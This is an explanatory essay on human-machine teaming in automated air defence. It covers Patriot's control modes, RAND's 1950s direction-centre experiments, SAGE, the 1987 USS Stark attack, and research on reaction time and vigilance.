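# Human-machine teaming and the human operator as the limiting element in automated defence systems

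## What an operator does in an automated defence system

Human-machine teaming divides a task between people and automated systems so that each does what the other does badly. In air defence, a radar and a computer detect an incoming aircraft or missile, identify it and guide a weapon towards it, while a person at a console, the operator, controls or supervises the equipment. The machines do their share faster than any person could, so engineers and military planners have long described the operator as the limiting element, the part that holds back everything else. This description is sometimes right, but it covers several different complaints and is hard to interpret without knowing what the operator does.

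The Patriot, the U.S. Army's main air and missile defence system, is a useful example because public manuals list the controls on its console. According to *Patriot*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS, 18 countries operate the system, and a typical battery has a radar, a control station, several launchers and vehicles that supply power. For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers about their work. The control station has a crew of three: a tactical control officer, an assistant and a communications operator. The officer's main job is to protect friendly aircraft, and only the officer and the assistant operate the weapon.

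### One engagement, from detection to intercept

Much of the human judgement in an engagement goes into setting up the system, before any target appears. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (2016), an online copy of a field manual from February 1997, lists what operators enter into the weapons control computer at this stage: the battery's position, the areas to watch, priorities, launch zones and engagement doctrine.

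The machine does almost all of the detection. The computer controls each action the radar takes as it searches, and no crew member scans the sky. An operator can shape the zone that the radar covers or switch off its transmissions.

The radar follows each object it finds, and the computer keeps a track, a running record of the object's position and path. The operator chooses which tracks the scope shows (friendly, unknown, hostile, or within a given altitude band) and selects one with a cursor to see its data and flight history. The operator can also drop a track altogether.

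The next two judgements are classification and identification. Classification means deciding what the object is: an aircraft, a cruise missile, a ballistic missile, or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Identification means deciding whose it is. The computer suggests an answer to both. To identify an object, it can use "identification, friend or foe", a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The operator can also order a fresh challenge or enter an identity by hand. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that people contribute most at this stage, by bringing outside information and context that the radar lacks, such as a known flight route or a call from another unit. (Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, had by then worked on Patriot, on and off, for more than 35 years.) Most of the soldiers who spoke to Drzymala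 and colleagues did not find identification troublesome, because procedure divides it among several people. They said trouble could start when the main communications link failed, or when several tracks, faults and orders arrived together.

The computer then works out which tracks are hostile and threatening, and in what order to engage them. A standing order, the weapon control status, governs doubtful cases. Under "weapons tight" the battery may fire only at targets identified as hostile; under "weapons free" it may fire at anything not positively identified as a friend; under "weapons hold" it may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. The battery may therefore fire at an unknown aircraft under weapons free but not under weapons tight. It may also need permission from outside the control station. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and in Hawley's account an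 Air Force controller holds the authority to engage.

To fire, the operator selects a method (one missile followed by a check of the result, two with a set delay between them, or two as fast as possible) and presses a launch switch. The computer sends the command to a launcher, which must be in "operate" rather than "standby". Nearly everything after that is automatic. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a later manual, describes how the radar picks up the missile in flight, the computer steers it near the target, the missile's own seeker finds the target, and the fuse arms at the proper moment.

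The operator can still only stop or prevent an engagement, and the 1997 manual describes three buttons for doing so. "Hold fire" and "cease fire" both stop the engagement, but only "hold fire" also orders any missile already flying to the target to destroy itself. "Engage hold" prevents automatic launches against that target. In ordinary English "hold fire" sounds milder than "cease fire", so a crew has to learn the difference and remember it under pressure.

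### Who fires: the control modes

Hawley places the control of such systems on a continuum. Under manual control, people perform most or all of the task. When people are in the loop, they keep selected key functions and make most or all of the decisions, and a weapon cannot fire until a person authorises it. When people are on the loop, the system runs by itself while they set goals, monitor it and intervene, so a weapon fires unless a person stops it. Under full autonomy, the machine controls everything and nobody can intervene.

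Patriot can be switched between the two middle positions, semi-automatic and automatic, with the same radar and crew. In semi-automatic mode, the computer ranks the targets, but no missile launches until the operator acts. In automatic mode, the computer carries out the engagement, and the missile launches if the operator does nothing.

Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes fit adjacent levels on a ten-level scale of automation devised by Thomas Sheridan, the engineer behind much of the theory in this field. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) reproduce the scale in *The Human Side of Automation*. At level 5, which fits semi-automatic Patriot, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6, which fits automatic Patriot, it gives the operator a limited time to veto. At level 10 it acts and ignores the operator. A veto is useful only if the operator has enough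 time to decide, and against ballistic missiles there may be only a few seconds. Hawley considers such engagements too complex and too short for a person in the loop. He also accepts a high level of automation against a saturation attack, which presents more simultaneous threats than the defence can handle one by one. But he criticises Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, because it gives the operator few points at which to influence the computer's logic while it runs.

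The labels also describe only the firing decision. In semi-automatic mode, the crew is in the loop for the shot, but the computer has already found, tracked, classified and ranked the target, so the operator relies on its assessment when authorising an attack. People use the terms loosely. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that Raytheon, which makes Patriot, has advertised automated operations with a "man-in-the-loop (human) override", although an override is on-the-loop control under Hawley's definitions. In the Army's 1997 manual, "autonomous operation" means that a crewed battery has no communications with higher authority.

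Weapons that work this way are not new, and they are not confined to the Army. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, lists Patriot and two naval systems, the Aegis combat system and the Phalanx close-in gun, as weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person firing each shot. How much control a person has depends on the crew's training as well as the position of the switch. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

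### Supervising, understanding and trusting the machine

Supervisory control means that a machine runs the task while a person sets goals, monitors and steps in when needed. Sheridan developed the idea for spacecraft, because radio delay prevented ground controllers from steering in real time and some of the control had to be on board. For a Patriot crew, Drzymala and colleagues define it as the ability to understand how mission, settings and roles fit together, set the system up accordingly, read its data correctly, respond, and adapt when conditions change.

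Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is present, what it means and what it will do next. An operator with full awareness sees a descending track, understands that it is an airliner on approach and expects it to turn towards the runway. An operator with only partial awareness may see the track without knowing what it is or where it will go.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other information contradicts it (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*). People can also make the opposite error and reject correct output. Modern War Institute's *The System and the Singularity* describes both reactions to military AI. Researchers are still studying how strongly either tendency affects soldiers, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) tested for both among cadets at the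 U.S. Military Academy.

Human-machine teaming is the loosest of these terms, and it reflects an old dispute about how to divide work between people and machines. The psychologist Paul Fitts proposed in 1951 that designers give people the tasks people do well and machines the tasks machines do well. By 1963 Jordan had objected that this treats the two as rivals for the same jobs, and argued that they should perform tasks together. The modern idea of a team is close to Jordan's. In practice, designers often automated whatever a machine could do, an approach Hawley and colleagues trace to Alphonse Chapanis in 1970. This leaves the operator with whatever was too hard or too expensive to automate. Those tasks may add up to too much work or to almost none, and too little is a more serious problem than it seems because people are bad at monitoring a screen when little is happening. The tasks may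 also not form a coherent job, which makes it hard for the operator to build a mental model of the system. Without one, the operator cannot tell when the system is going wrong.

### Three meanings of "limiting element"

The operator can be the slowest step in an engagement, the least reliable step, or the limit on how many systems a force can use at once. These problems need very different remedies, as an invented example shows.

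A small base defends itself against drones with one launcher and one operator. Its radar detects a drone 45 seconds before impact. Tracking and classification take 5 seconds and the interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach the drone, which leaves a time budget of 20 seconds for the operator's decision. The operator needs 25 seconds, making this the slowest step, and the interceptor arrives 5 seconds too late. A longer-range radar would fix this, and a clearer display or a switch to automatic mode might too.

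The base buys the better radar, which gives 105 seconds of warning and a time budget of 80 seconds. The operator now has time to spare. But friendly aircraft use the same airspace, and the computer labels 2 in every 100 of them hostile. The operator catches half of these mistakes, so the base still fires on 1 friendly aircraft in 100. The human check is now the least reliable step, and a faster operator would not help. A second, independent means of identification would help, as would practice on the cases that the computer gets wrong. Automatic mode, which helped when the problem was speed, would double the number of friendly aircraft fired on to 2 in 100 if nobody stepped in.

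Next the base buys nine more launchers. Each needs its own operator and only four are on shift, so six launchers stand idle. The number of operators now limits the defence. To use a fifth launcher, the base needs more people or a console from which one person can run several launchers; quicker or more accurate decisions will not help. With a shared console, however, decision time becomes a limit again. If four drones arrive together and one operator clears them in turn at 25 seconds each, the third decision comes at 75 seconds, just in time, and the fourth at 100 seconds, 20 seconds too late.

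### Four explanations for a failure

When an automated defence system with a human operator goes wrong, investigators can blame the operator for being too slow or for having stopped paying attention. They can blame the machine for being badly designed or brittle, Hawley's word for algorithms that cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. They can also blame the division of work between the two, if it left the operator a job that hardly anyone could do well, or the organisation, for failing to train and equip the crew.

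These four are hard to separate because one error at the console can fit all of them. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users), Hawley (2007) linked all four in a causal chain to explain how Patriot crews came to shoot down two allied aircraft in 2003. The chain starts with designers who automated functions without working out what the crew would still have to do, and the operators' misplaced trust comes near the end.

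Still, the explanations have different implications. If the operator was the problem, a few more seconds or a fresher operator should have changed the outcome. If the machine was the problem, it displayed the wrong answer before the operator acted. If the work was badly divided between them, even alert and experienced crews should fail. If the organisation was the problem, two services with similar technology should get different results. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* offers some support for this last explanation. It compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and concludes that organisations can employ the same technologies differently, depending on doctrine, training and certification.

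The soldiers interviewed in 2019 tended to agree. Drzymala and colleagues asked them to rank eight problems by the harm each could do to a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works had a median score of 8, and automation bias a median of 2. Many said they had learned the system largely by themselves, often on deployment. These are opinions rather than measurements of performance, and the low score for automation bias may understate the problem. The Army's air defence warrant officers, its technical specialists, worried about it more than the others did. The researchers suspected that soldiers have to know the system well before they can see the danger, but the groups were too small to test that.

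## The soldier as the weak link: RAND's air-defence experiments, 1952–1954

Engineers described the operator as the limiting element before air defence had computers. A gunner in the Second World War tracked an aircraft by turning handwheels, so his reaction time and unsteady hand directly affected the gun's aim. The engineers who built the motors could calculate how each part responded to a signal, and some began to treat the gunner the same way. In 1947 the British engineer Arnold Tustin described a gunner's tracking with the kind of equations used for machinery. In this kind of analysis, the gunner is a component with a longer delay than the others and some random error.

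In *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems* (1954), Henry Birmingham and Franklin Taylor of the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory thought that people controlling machines performed best when they had least to do. A heavy turret or a submarine responds late to its controls, so to steer it well the operator has to judge by feel where it points, how fast it is turning and how that speed is changing. Birmingham and Taylor wanted the machine to do these calculations, so that the operator would only have to make a movement in proportion to the error on the display, as a simple amplifier does. This is good advice for steering, where there is one signal to follow and an error to measure, but it is less help to someone who has to decide which of fifty aircraft to worry about.

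Paul Fitts gave people more credit in his 1951 list, which appeared in the Committee on Aviation Psychology's long-range research plan for air navigation and traffic control. He considered people better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large store, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. He considered machines better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating a routine, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. Air defence needs both kinds of work, such as picking out a bomber on a cluttered radar scope, which suits people, and updating the positions of a hundred aircraft, which suits machines. In 1952 no machine in service could do the updating, so people did both kinds of work.

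Analysts predicting the performance of a whole defence usually dealt with people more crudely. They applied a "degradation factor" to the system's predicted effectiveness, according to Chapman (1957) in *Simulation in RAND's System Research Laboratory*. If the radars, radios and fighters could in theory stop 80 bombers out of 100, an analyst who set the factor at 0.7 would predict 56 (these numbers are invented). Anyone who uses a single number like this assumes that the crew wastes the same share of the equipment's potential however it trains and organises its work. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was still calling people the weakest link in defence systems.

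### A simulated direction centre

RAND was a research corporation in Santa Monica, California, that advised the U.S. Air Force. In August 1950 John Kennedy, a psychologist and consultant there, pointed out the need to study how people behave in man-machine systems. RAND set up the Systems Research Laboratory in May 1951, and by October its staff included Kennedy, two more psychologists, William Biel and Robert Chapman, and the mathematician Allen Newell. In *The Systems Research Laboratory and Its Program*, Chapman (1952) described the laboratory's subject as man-machine systems, "with particular emphasis on the men and their organizational properties". Unlike Birmingham and Taylor, who studied one person at one control, RAND wanted to study a roomful of people who depended on each other.

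The laboratory built a copy of the air defence direction centre at Tacoma, Washington, with partial models of three early-warning stations. A direction centre was the room from which the Air Force watched a region's airspace and sent fighters to intercept intruders. The replica stood at the back of a billiard hall, according to *The System Builders* (Baum, 1981), a history by an employee of the company that later took over the work. Some of the crew watched blips on radar scopes, others plotted tracks on transparent boards, and others passed messages by headphone and intercom.

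The staff had no computer that could drive the scopes live, so they calculated each attack in advance and printed it. Patterns of 1s and 8s on continuous paper stood for aircraft. The paper sat in a box lit from behind and moved forward every thirty seconds to represent one radar scan. A 100-minute exercise with eight radars needed 1,600 printed displays, and the staff timed 80 teletype messages to go with them. They worked out the results of the crew's decisions by hand, such as the duel between a fighter and the bomber it had reached. The exercises ran in real time, and Chapman says the laboratory crew matched a real one man for man.

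Four crews worked in the replica. The dates and durations below come from Marzocco (1956), in *The Story of SDD*, an internal history of the RAND division that grew out of the laboratory.

| Run | Dates | Crew | Length | What was different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casey | 4 February to 8 June 1952 | 28 college students | About four months | The first run, meant as a study of how organisations behave |
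| Cowboy | January and February 1953 | Air Force | About five weeks, eight hours a day | Added a neighbouring direction centre and the division's control centre |
| Cobra | February 1954 | Military | Five weeks | Also served to introduce new RAND staff to the work |
| Cogwheel | From 17 June 1954 | Air Force | Two weeks | Mainly taught officers how to run such training |

RAND's *Cogwheel* (1955), a note on a film about the last run, gives its crew size as 40. Chapman's summary, written three years after that run, simplifies the record by describing four experiments, each with about forty men and lasting six weeks. That is roughly right for Cowboy and Cobra, but Casey had fewer people and lasted much longer, and Cogwheel lasted only a fortnight.

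In Cowboy, the experimenters made the problems harder at intervals over about five weeks, or roughly 200 hours of work if the crew kept to a five-day week. They recorded what the crew did in each exercise and promptly told everyone how the station as a whole had performed. Baum adds that they avoided grading or criticising individuals.

Chapman explained the reasoning in the language of control engineering. A crew that wants to reach a goal and can see how far it fell short has an error signal, which should prompt it to change how it works. Engineers had already analysed the gunner as part of a feedback loop. RAND's psychologists applied the idea to the whole crew and let the crew decide what to change.

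### What the crews learned

Chapman reports that the crews learned "surprisingly well" and increased the load they could handle several fold, but he gives no number of tracks, so the increase can't be converted into aircraft per hour. Baum writes that the students in Casey handled every increase in difficulty and eventually outperformed the Air Force professionals the experimenters had watched in the field. Marzocco says that the military crew in Cowboy then repeated the students' success, handling problems that would have been impossible for it without the training.

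In Chapman's account, the crews made these gains by learning to tell important information from unimportant and by finding shortcuts in their procedures for handling it. He does not claim that anyone saw or moved faster.

An example, again with invented numbers, shows how much selection can achieve. A crew that can plot 60 positions a minute, and plots every aircraft once a minute, can follow 60 aircraft. Suppose that only one aircraft in six matters, because the rest are airliners on known routes, and that the crew plots the airliners only once every five minutes. It can then follow 180 aircraft without working any faster, because the 30 that matter need 30 plots a minute and the 150 airliners need another 30. If the crew also finds a shorter way to pass each report and can plot 90 positions a minute, it can follow 270 aircraft.

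But the gain from selection depends on how many of the aircraft matter. If half of them do, the same crew at 60 plots a minute can follow only 100 aircraft. If all of them do, as in a saturation attack, the crew is back to 60 because it can't neglect any, and only the shorter procedures would still help. Selection also makes a crew slower to notice that a supposed airliner is a bomber, because it checks airliners only every five minutes.

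The laboratory's crews also cared deeply about the outcome. According to the experimenters, whom Baum quotes, the military crew grew louder during attacks, men got to their feet, and some reported bad dreams about attackers coming in with no interceptor available. One officer slipped off a platform during an attack and broke his leg. The rest of the crew kept working, so the experimenters did not find out for about ten minutes. The officer returned the next day in a cast. This is good evidence that the simulation felt real, but it also means that the results come from unusually committed people, who had an audience of scientists and, during Cowboy, visiting Air Force officers.

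The experimenters' 1959 paper, *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments*, concluded that complex systems can perform as desired only if designers and managers allow for flexible operation, and that flexibility comes from using people's ability to learn. This is close to the opposite of Birmingham and Taylor's advice, because an operator who only passes on a signal has no chance to discover that half of the signals do not matter.

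The two views concern different jobs, so they do not strictly contradict each other. Steering a turret has a correct answer at each instant, and the designer can know in advance how to calculate it. But nobody had worked out the best way to run a direction centre under attack. Chapman argued that the people operating a system could perform well in situations too complicated for scientific analysts to solve. If so, a designer who fixed the procedures too early would have built bad ones into the equipment.

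### From the laboratory to the radar stations

The Air Force was more interested in the training than in the theory. RAND briefed the Air Defense Command on Casey in August 1952, and the command agreed to supply the officers and airmen for Cowboy. Fourteen officers from its headquarters, including the vice-commander, Major General Frederick Smith, watched parts of that run. A joint study group met in April 1953 and a month later recommended that the command adopt a System Training Program, which would give whole teams realistic exercises and immediate feedback on their results. The command's chief of staff told Air Force headquarters that the programme offered "the most outstanding improvement of all items being considered".

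Headquarters wanted a field test before it paid for anything larger. In August 1953 RAND received a fourteen-month, $1.2 million contract to install the programme in one air division in southern California. Crews were to train at their own stations and on their own radar scopes, so printed paper would no longer work. RAND's engineers designed a device that read simulated flights from 70-millimetre film and displayed them as blips. An aircraft that passed between two stations had to appear on both sets of scopes at the right moments.

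The first station began training in August 1954. Air Force testers found the new equipment unsuitable without changes and passed it a year later. Marzocco says the programme was clearly working, but his evidence is that several generals watched it and recognised its importance. He does not compare trained stations with untrained ones, which would have been the natural way to check whether the laboratory's result held in the field.

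The Air Force had already approved expanding the programme to about 150 sites in October 1954. By mid-May 1956 RAND had installed it in seven air divisions, each of which received two new exercises a month. A laboratory of half a dozen people had become a division larger than the rest of RAND. In October 1956 RAND's trustees voted to turn it into a separate non-profit company, the System Development Corporation, which began formal operations in December 1957.

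### What SAGE took over from the operators

The new company's second job was to write programs for the computers that would replace much of the manual work. The system, called SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), was developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory. In 1950 a committee under the physicist George Valley had recommended an automated air defence, with a computer in each region that would turn radar data into tracks. The Air Force later adopted the system and opened the first centre, in New Jersey, in June 1958. Estimates of SAGE's cost range from $4 billion to $12 billion.

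| Task | Manual direction centre | SAGE direction centre |
|---|---|---|
| Turning radar returns into tracks | People watched scopes and plotted positions on boards | The computer received the data and built the tracks |
| Passing information on | People used telephones, headphones and teletype | The computer sent and displayed most of it |
| Identifying aircraft | People compared tracks with flight plans | People decided, with the computer's help |
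| Choosing and directing interceptors | People | People chose and gave the commands; the computer supplied guidance |

This division of labour follows Fitts's list quite closely, with the computer doing the calculation and routine work and people making the judgements. The computer also took over much of the work that RAND's crews had learned to cut short. Crews no longer needed to neglect airliners to save time on plotting, because the computer could plot them all.

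SAGE did not reduce the need for people. Marzocco expected it to require more personnel, more skill from each of them and better team coordination. The air-defence crew at one SAGE centre numbered over a hundred, more than twice the size of the Cogwheel crew, although the two are not directly comparable because the Air Force planned far fewer SAGE centres than it had radar stations. The Air Defense Command asked RAND to provide system training for SAGE as well, and the programmers enabled the computer to run simulated exercises alongside live operations. Yet when *Newsweek* reported the opening in 1958, it described the system as a supplement to the "fallible, comparatively slow-reacting mind and hand of man".

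As machines do more of the work, crews may gain less capacity by reorganising it. RAND's crews could multiply their capacity partly because they carried out the whole process themselves and could change any step, whereas an operator supervising a fixed program has fewer steps to change. Decades later, the Army had to ask what Patriot crews needed to learn when the computer did most of the engagement.

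### How far the result reaches

The experiments are a weak test of what causes improvement. There were only four crews, and no comparison crew practised without feedback or received feedback without the rising load. Chapman attributes the learning to practice under realistic conditions and knowledge of results, but the design cannot separate the two or show how much the crews just learned the simulator's patterns. The experimenters changed their methods as they went, and the 1959 paper presents the work as a search that included mistakes. *Simulating Systems Expertise*, a conference paper on the history of the experiments, adds that the psychologists had to keep intervening in the system they were trying to observe. The people who reported the success either ran the programme or worked for the organisations that grew out of it.

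Despite these objections, the experiments support a more modest conclusion, that people do not reduce a system's effectiveness by a fixed share. If they did, no crew should be able to multiply its capacity with the same equipment, so a single crew that does so refutes the idea of a fixed loss, even without a control group. The exact cause of the improvement remains open, but an analyst who had measured one of these crews in its first week would have badly underestimated what it could do later. Much of what looked like a human limit came from the crew's procedures, which the crew could change. This supports the organisational explanation for poor performance, because the Air Force decided how often crews practised and whether they learned how they had done.

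The experiments do not show that training can solve every problem of overload, because the attackers in the laboratory could not adapt. RAND calculated their flights in advance, reasoning that the crew's actions would have little effect on them. A real enemy who discovered which tracks a crew ignored could try to imitate them.

The experiments also measured the wrong quantity for missile defence. They measured load capacity, the number of aircraft a crew can handle in a given period, but a missile defence may fail because one decision takes too long, even if there is only one missile and the crew has nothing else to do. Better procedures shorten the queue, so each track waits less when the room is busy. They may also remove some steps from handling a single track, but a person still needs time to see it, understand it and respond.

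Bombers gave crews plenty of time for this. A bomber flying at 600 miles an hour that appears on radar 200 miles away takes 20 minutes to arrive, or 40 scans of RAND's simulated radar. A missile travelling two miles a second would cross the same distance in 100 seconds, so the crew would see it only three or four times before it hit. SAGE was not built to defend against missiles either. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, two months before the System Development Corporation began formal operations.

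## How fast people react and how long they can watch: the attack on USS Stark, 1987

In the 1950s a crew had about twenty minutes between a bomber appearing on radar and arriving overhead, but an anti-ship missile leaves a crew only a minute or two. On the evening of 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two French-made Exocet missiles at USS Stark, an American frigate patrolling the Persian Gulf during the war between Iran and Iraq. The first struck about two minutes after launch and the second 20 to 30 seconds later. Thirty-seven sailors died. The ship carried a gun built to shoot down such missiles, but the crew never fired it or any other weapon.

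The captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters three days after the attack that there had been "only a few seconds" for defensive measures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. The Navy's investigators disagreed. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes their conclusion that the combat system, "if properly employed", could have defended the ship from the first hit.

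### Eleven minutes on the radar

The investigators, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, reconstructed the events of the evening from testimony and recorded radio traffic. The U.S. Navy (2018) released a copy of their report under the Freedom of Information Act.

An American radar plane picked up the Iraqi aircraft at about 8 p.m., and the destroyer USS Coontz relayed its track to the Stark. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, Brindel knew of the aircraft within minutes, when it was still about 200 nautical miles away. At 8.15 he stopped in the combat information centre, the room where the crew watches the radars and controls the weapons. He told the tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, to watch the aircraft closely. Moncrief ran the room and could order weapons to fire.

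Such flights were routine. Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 of these missions in the previous nine months and hit 40 ships, but they had never attacked an American warship.

At 8.55 Brindel, now on the bridge, asked why the ship's own radar did not show the aircraft. A sailor reached over a colleague's shoulder and switched the air-search radar to its 80-mile setting, and the aircraft appeared at 8.58, about 70 miles out. Brindel left for his cabin at about that time, and nobody told him that the aircraft was now on radar.

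At 9.02 a radar operator told Moncrief that the aircraft would pass within four miles of the ship. In the same minute the aircraft's radar locked on to the ship for several seconds. At 9.03, with the aircraft 43 miles away, the operator asked permission to send a standard radio warning, and Moncrief replied, "No, wait". The watch expected the aircraft to fly past and was already gathering data for the report it would have to file. The executive officer, the ship's second-in-command, came in at 9.04 to discuss administrative matters. He saw that Moncrief was busy and waited there until the first missile hit, without finding out what was happening.

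The aircraft turned towards the Stark at 9.05, from 32.5 miles away, and nobody noticed. At 9.07 it fired the first missile from 22.5 miles. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon and reported it as something on the surface. Moncrief then noticed the aircraft's new course on the radar, and almost everything the crew did to defend itself came after that. He sent for Brindel, whom nobody could find. He told an ensign to take over the weapons control console, so the executive officer, who was sitting there, had to get up.

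At 9.08 the aircraft fired again, and the Stark sent its first radio warning. The second followed 37 seconds later, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). A technician went outside to arm the launchers for chaff, clouds of metallic strips that confuse a missile's radar, which took about 45 seconds. At 9.09 the lookout called "missile inbound" over the ship's telephone circuit. A sailor in the combat information centre received the call but did not pass it to Moncrief. About five seconds before the first missile hit, the ship's fire-control radar locked on to the aircraft rather than the missile.

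The crew therefore had eleven minutes after its own radar found the aircraft, four after the aircraft turned and two after the first launch. It spent up to half of the last four minutes without noticing the turn. (A naval-history blog, Naval Gazing (2025), identifies the aircraft as a Falcon 50, a converted business jet, and not the Mirage fighter of the official account. The crew's timeline stays the same either way.)

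### Why no weapon fired at the missiles

Most of the ship's defences worked, but few were ready.

| Equipment | Purpose | State during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Air-search radar | Finds and follows aircraft | Working, but its automatic detection and tracking unit was out of order |
| Radar-warning receiver | Recognises the radars of aircraft and missiles | Working, with its audible missile alarm off |
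| Two fire-control radars | Aim the ship's missiles and gun | One was searching and locked on in the last seconds; the other stayed on stand-by |
| Standard missiles and 76 mm gun | Hit aircraft and ships at a distance | Available, but nobody gave them a target |
| Chaff launchers | Decoy incoming missiles | Unarmed until shortly before the first hit |
| Phalanx gun | Shoots down missiles at close range | On stand-by throughout |

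The U.S. Naval Institute judged that the Standard missile could have hit the aircraft but not the Exocets, so only the Phalanx could have shot the Exocets down. Its operator had gone to the toilet at about 8.50 with the permission of the senior technician on watch. Neither man told Moncrief, and at 9.04 the technician sent a sailor to fetch the operator. The weapons control officer's seat was empty too, because the ensign assigned to it was also supervising the watch.

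Brindel said that the crew was switching the Phalanx from manual to automatic when the first missile struck, but the inquiry found that nobody had even switched it to manual. Officials told the Los Angeles Times (*Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*) that in manual mode the gun would not fire by itself but should have warned the crew. The inquiry's finding may therefore explain why no alarm sounded.

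Even automatic mode might not have saved the ship. The missiles came in near the edge of the arc the gun could cover, and the Stark never turned to give it a clearer shot. A wrongly connected wire had also made the gun fail one of its tests intermittently. The maintenance schedule called for a calibration firing every month, but the crew had not fired the gun for practice or calibration since 22 March because some of them thought they could fire it only in approved gunnery areas. Still, there is no evidence that the gun was unable to fire.

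The watch and the captain disagreed about how alert the ship was meant to be. Moncrief and the ensign believed it was in "Condition III White", while Brindel believed it was in "Condition III Yellow", a higher state of readiness. Yet the crew had been warned at a briefing in February that an indiscriminate attack was a significant danger, and Brindel had attended another briefing, on Iraqi attack flights, the day before the attack. The rules told captains to take graduated steps and stated that the Navy did not intend to absorb a first attack.

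Three days earlier an Iraqi aircraft had approached the Coontz. When it was 39 miles away, the crew radioed for identification, turned the ship side-on so that its weapons could bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The aircraft never turned towards the Coontz, so the ship's crew did not face the same test as the Stark's, but their response showed what a crew could do with similar warning. The Naval Institute account puts much of the blame on a peacetime Navy that worried more about shooting down a friendly aircraft than about being hit. The Coontz was part of the same Navy, which suggests that habits on board the Stark also mattered.

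### Reaction time

A person who expects one signal and has one response to make, such as pressing a button when a light comes on, takes about a fifth of a second. Choosing between responses takes longer. In 1885 the German researcher Merkel had people rest their fingers on ten keys and showed them a numeral, from 1 to 5 or from I to V. Each numeral belonged to one finger, which the person lifted as fast as possible. William Hick later used Merkel's data alongside his own, and Ray Hyman extended the work, as *Information Theory and Cognition* recounts. They found that reaction time rises with the logarithm of the number of choices, a pattern now known as the Hick–Hyman law:

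reaction time = a + b log₂ N

N is the number of equally likely choices. The constant a covers the time it takes to sense the signal and move, and b is the extra time for each doubling of the choices. Hick's own version used N + 1, because he counted "no signal" as one more possibility.

In easy tasks b can be as small as 30 to 40 milliseconds, according to *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing*. If a is 200 milliseconds and b is 40, a person takes 0.24 seconds to choose between two responses, 0.32 between eight and 0.36 between sixteen. If the signals match the responses so badly that b is four times as large, choosing between eight takes 0.68 seconds. A designer can therefore save some time by giving each warning an obvious response.

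Practice can also save time. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites experiments in which well-trained people responded equally fast however many choices they had. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* notes that the effect of the number of choices seems to vanish when people have over-learned a task. Hick's law is therefore a poor guide to the fixed limits of an experienced operator.

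Psychologists also dispute what the law means. Hick treated a person as a communication channel that can pass only a limited amount of information per second. Donald Laming, quoted in *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior*, objected that the theorem about such channels depends on coding many signals together, whereas these experiments present one at a time. If Laming is right, the formula can still predict reaction times well, but b does not measure a person's capacity and should not be used to calculate how many targets an operator can handle.

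When two signals come close together, the second response is also delayed, an effect known as the psychological refractory period. The person seems to finish choosing the first response before starting to choose the second. If each choice takes 0.3 seconds and the second signal arrives 0.1 seconds after the first, the second response comes about 0.2 seconds late.

All these delays are well under a second, while the Stark's crew had minutes. The laws describe people who already know which signals may come and how to respond to each. Someone who has lost track of a situation needs much longer. In a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the car handed back control, and they only had to follow a road. On the Stark, Moncrief took between one and two minutes to notice that the aircraft had turned (the inquiry's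 times do not quite agree). The executive officer stood nearby for about five minutes but never caught up on the situation because he did not ask about it.

### How long people can watch

People also get worse at noticing rare events after watching for a while. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols missed submarines, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test that resembled their work. People watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, one a second, for two hours. Occasionally it jumped two steps, and they had to press a key. They missed about one double jump in six during the first half-hour and about one in four during the second, with little change after that. This decline in detection is called the vigilance decrement, and most of it happens early, which matters for planning watches.

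The U.S. Army ran a larger programme at Fort Bliss, Texas, where it trained air-defence troops. In the *Ninth Army Human Factors Research and Development Conference* (1963), Bruce Bergum reported fifteen experiments on about 600 National Guard trainees. Each trainee sat in a soundproof booth facing a ring of 20 small red lamps that lit one after another, so a single light seemed to travel round the circle. The signal was a lamp that failed to light, which happened 6 to 24 times an hour, depending on the experiment.

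Trainees who worked alone for 90 minutes detected far fewer signals after the first half-hour. When they took a ten-minute break outside the booth after each half-hour, their detection rate stayed close to its starting level, whether signals were common or rare.

A second watcher helped mainly because either person could catch what the other missed. If two people each miss 30 signals in 100 and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 9. But Bergum found in one experiment that partners tended to perform alike, which reduces the benefit of a second watcher. If both people in half the pairs miss 50 signals in 100, and both people in the other half miss 10, the average person still misses 30, but the average pair misses 13.

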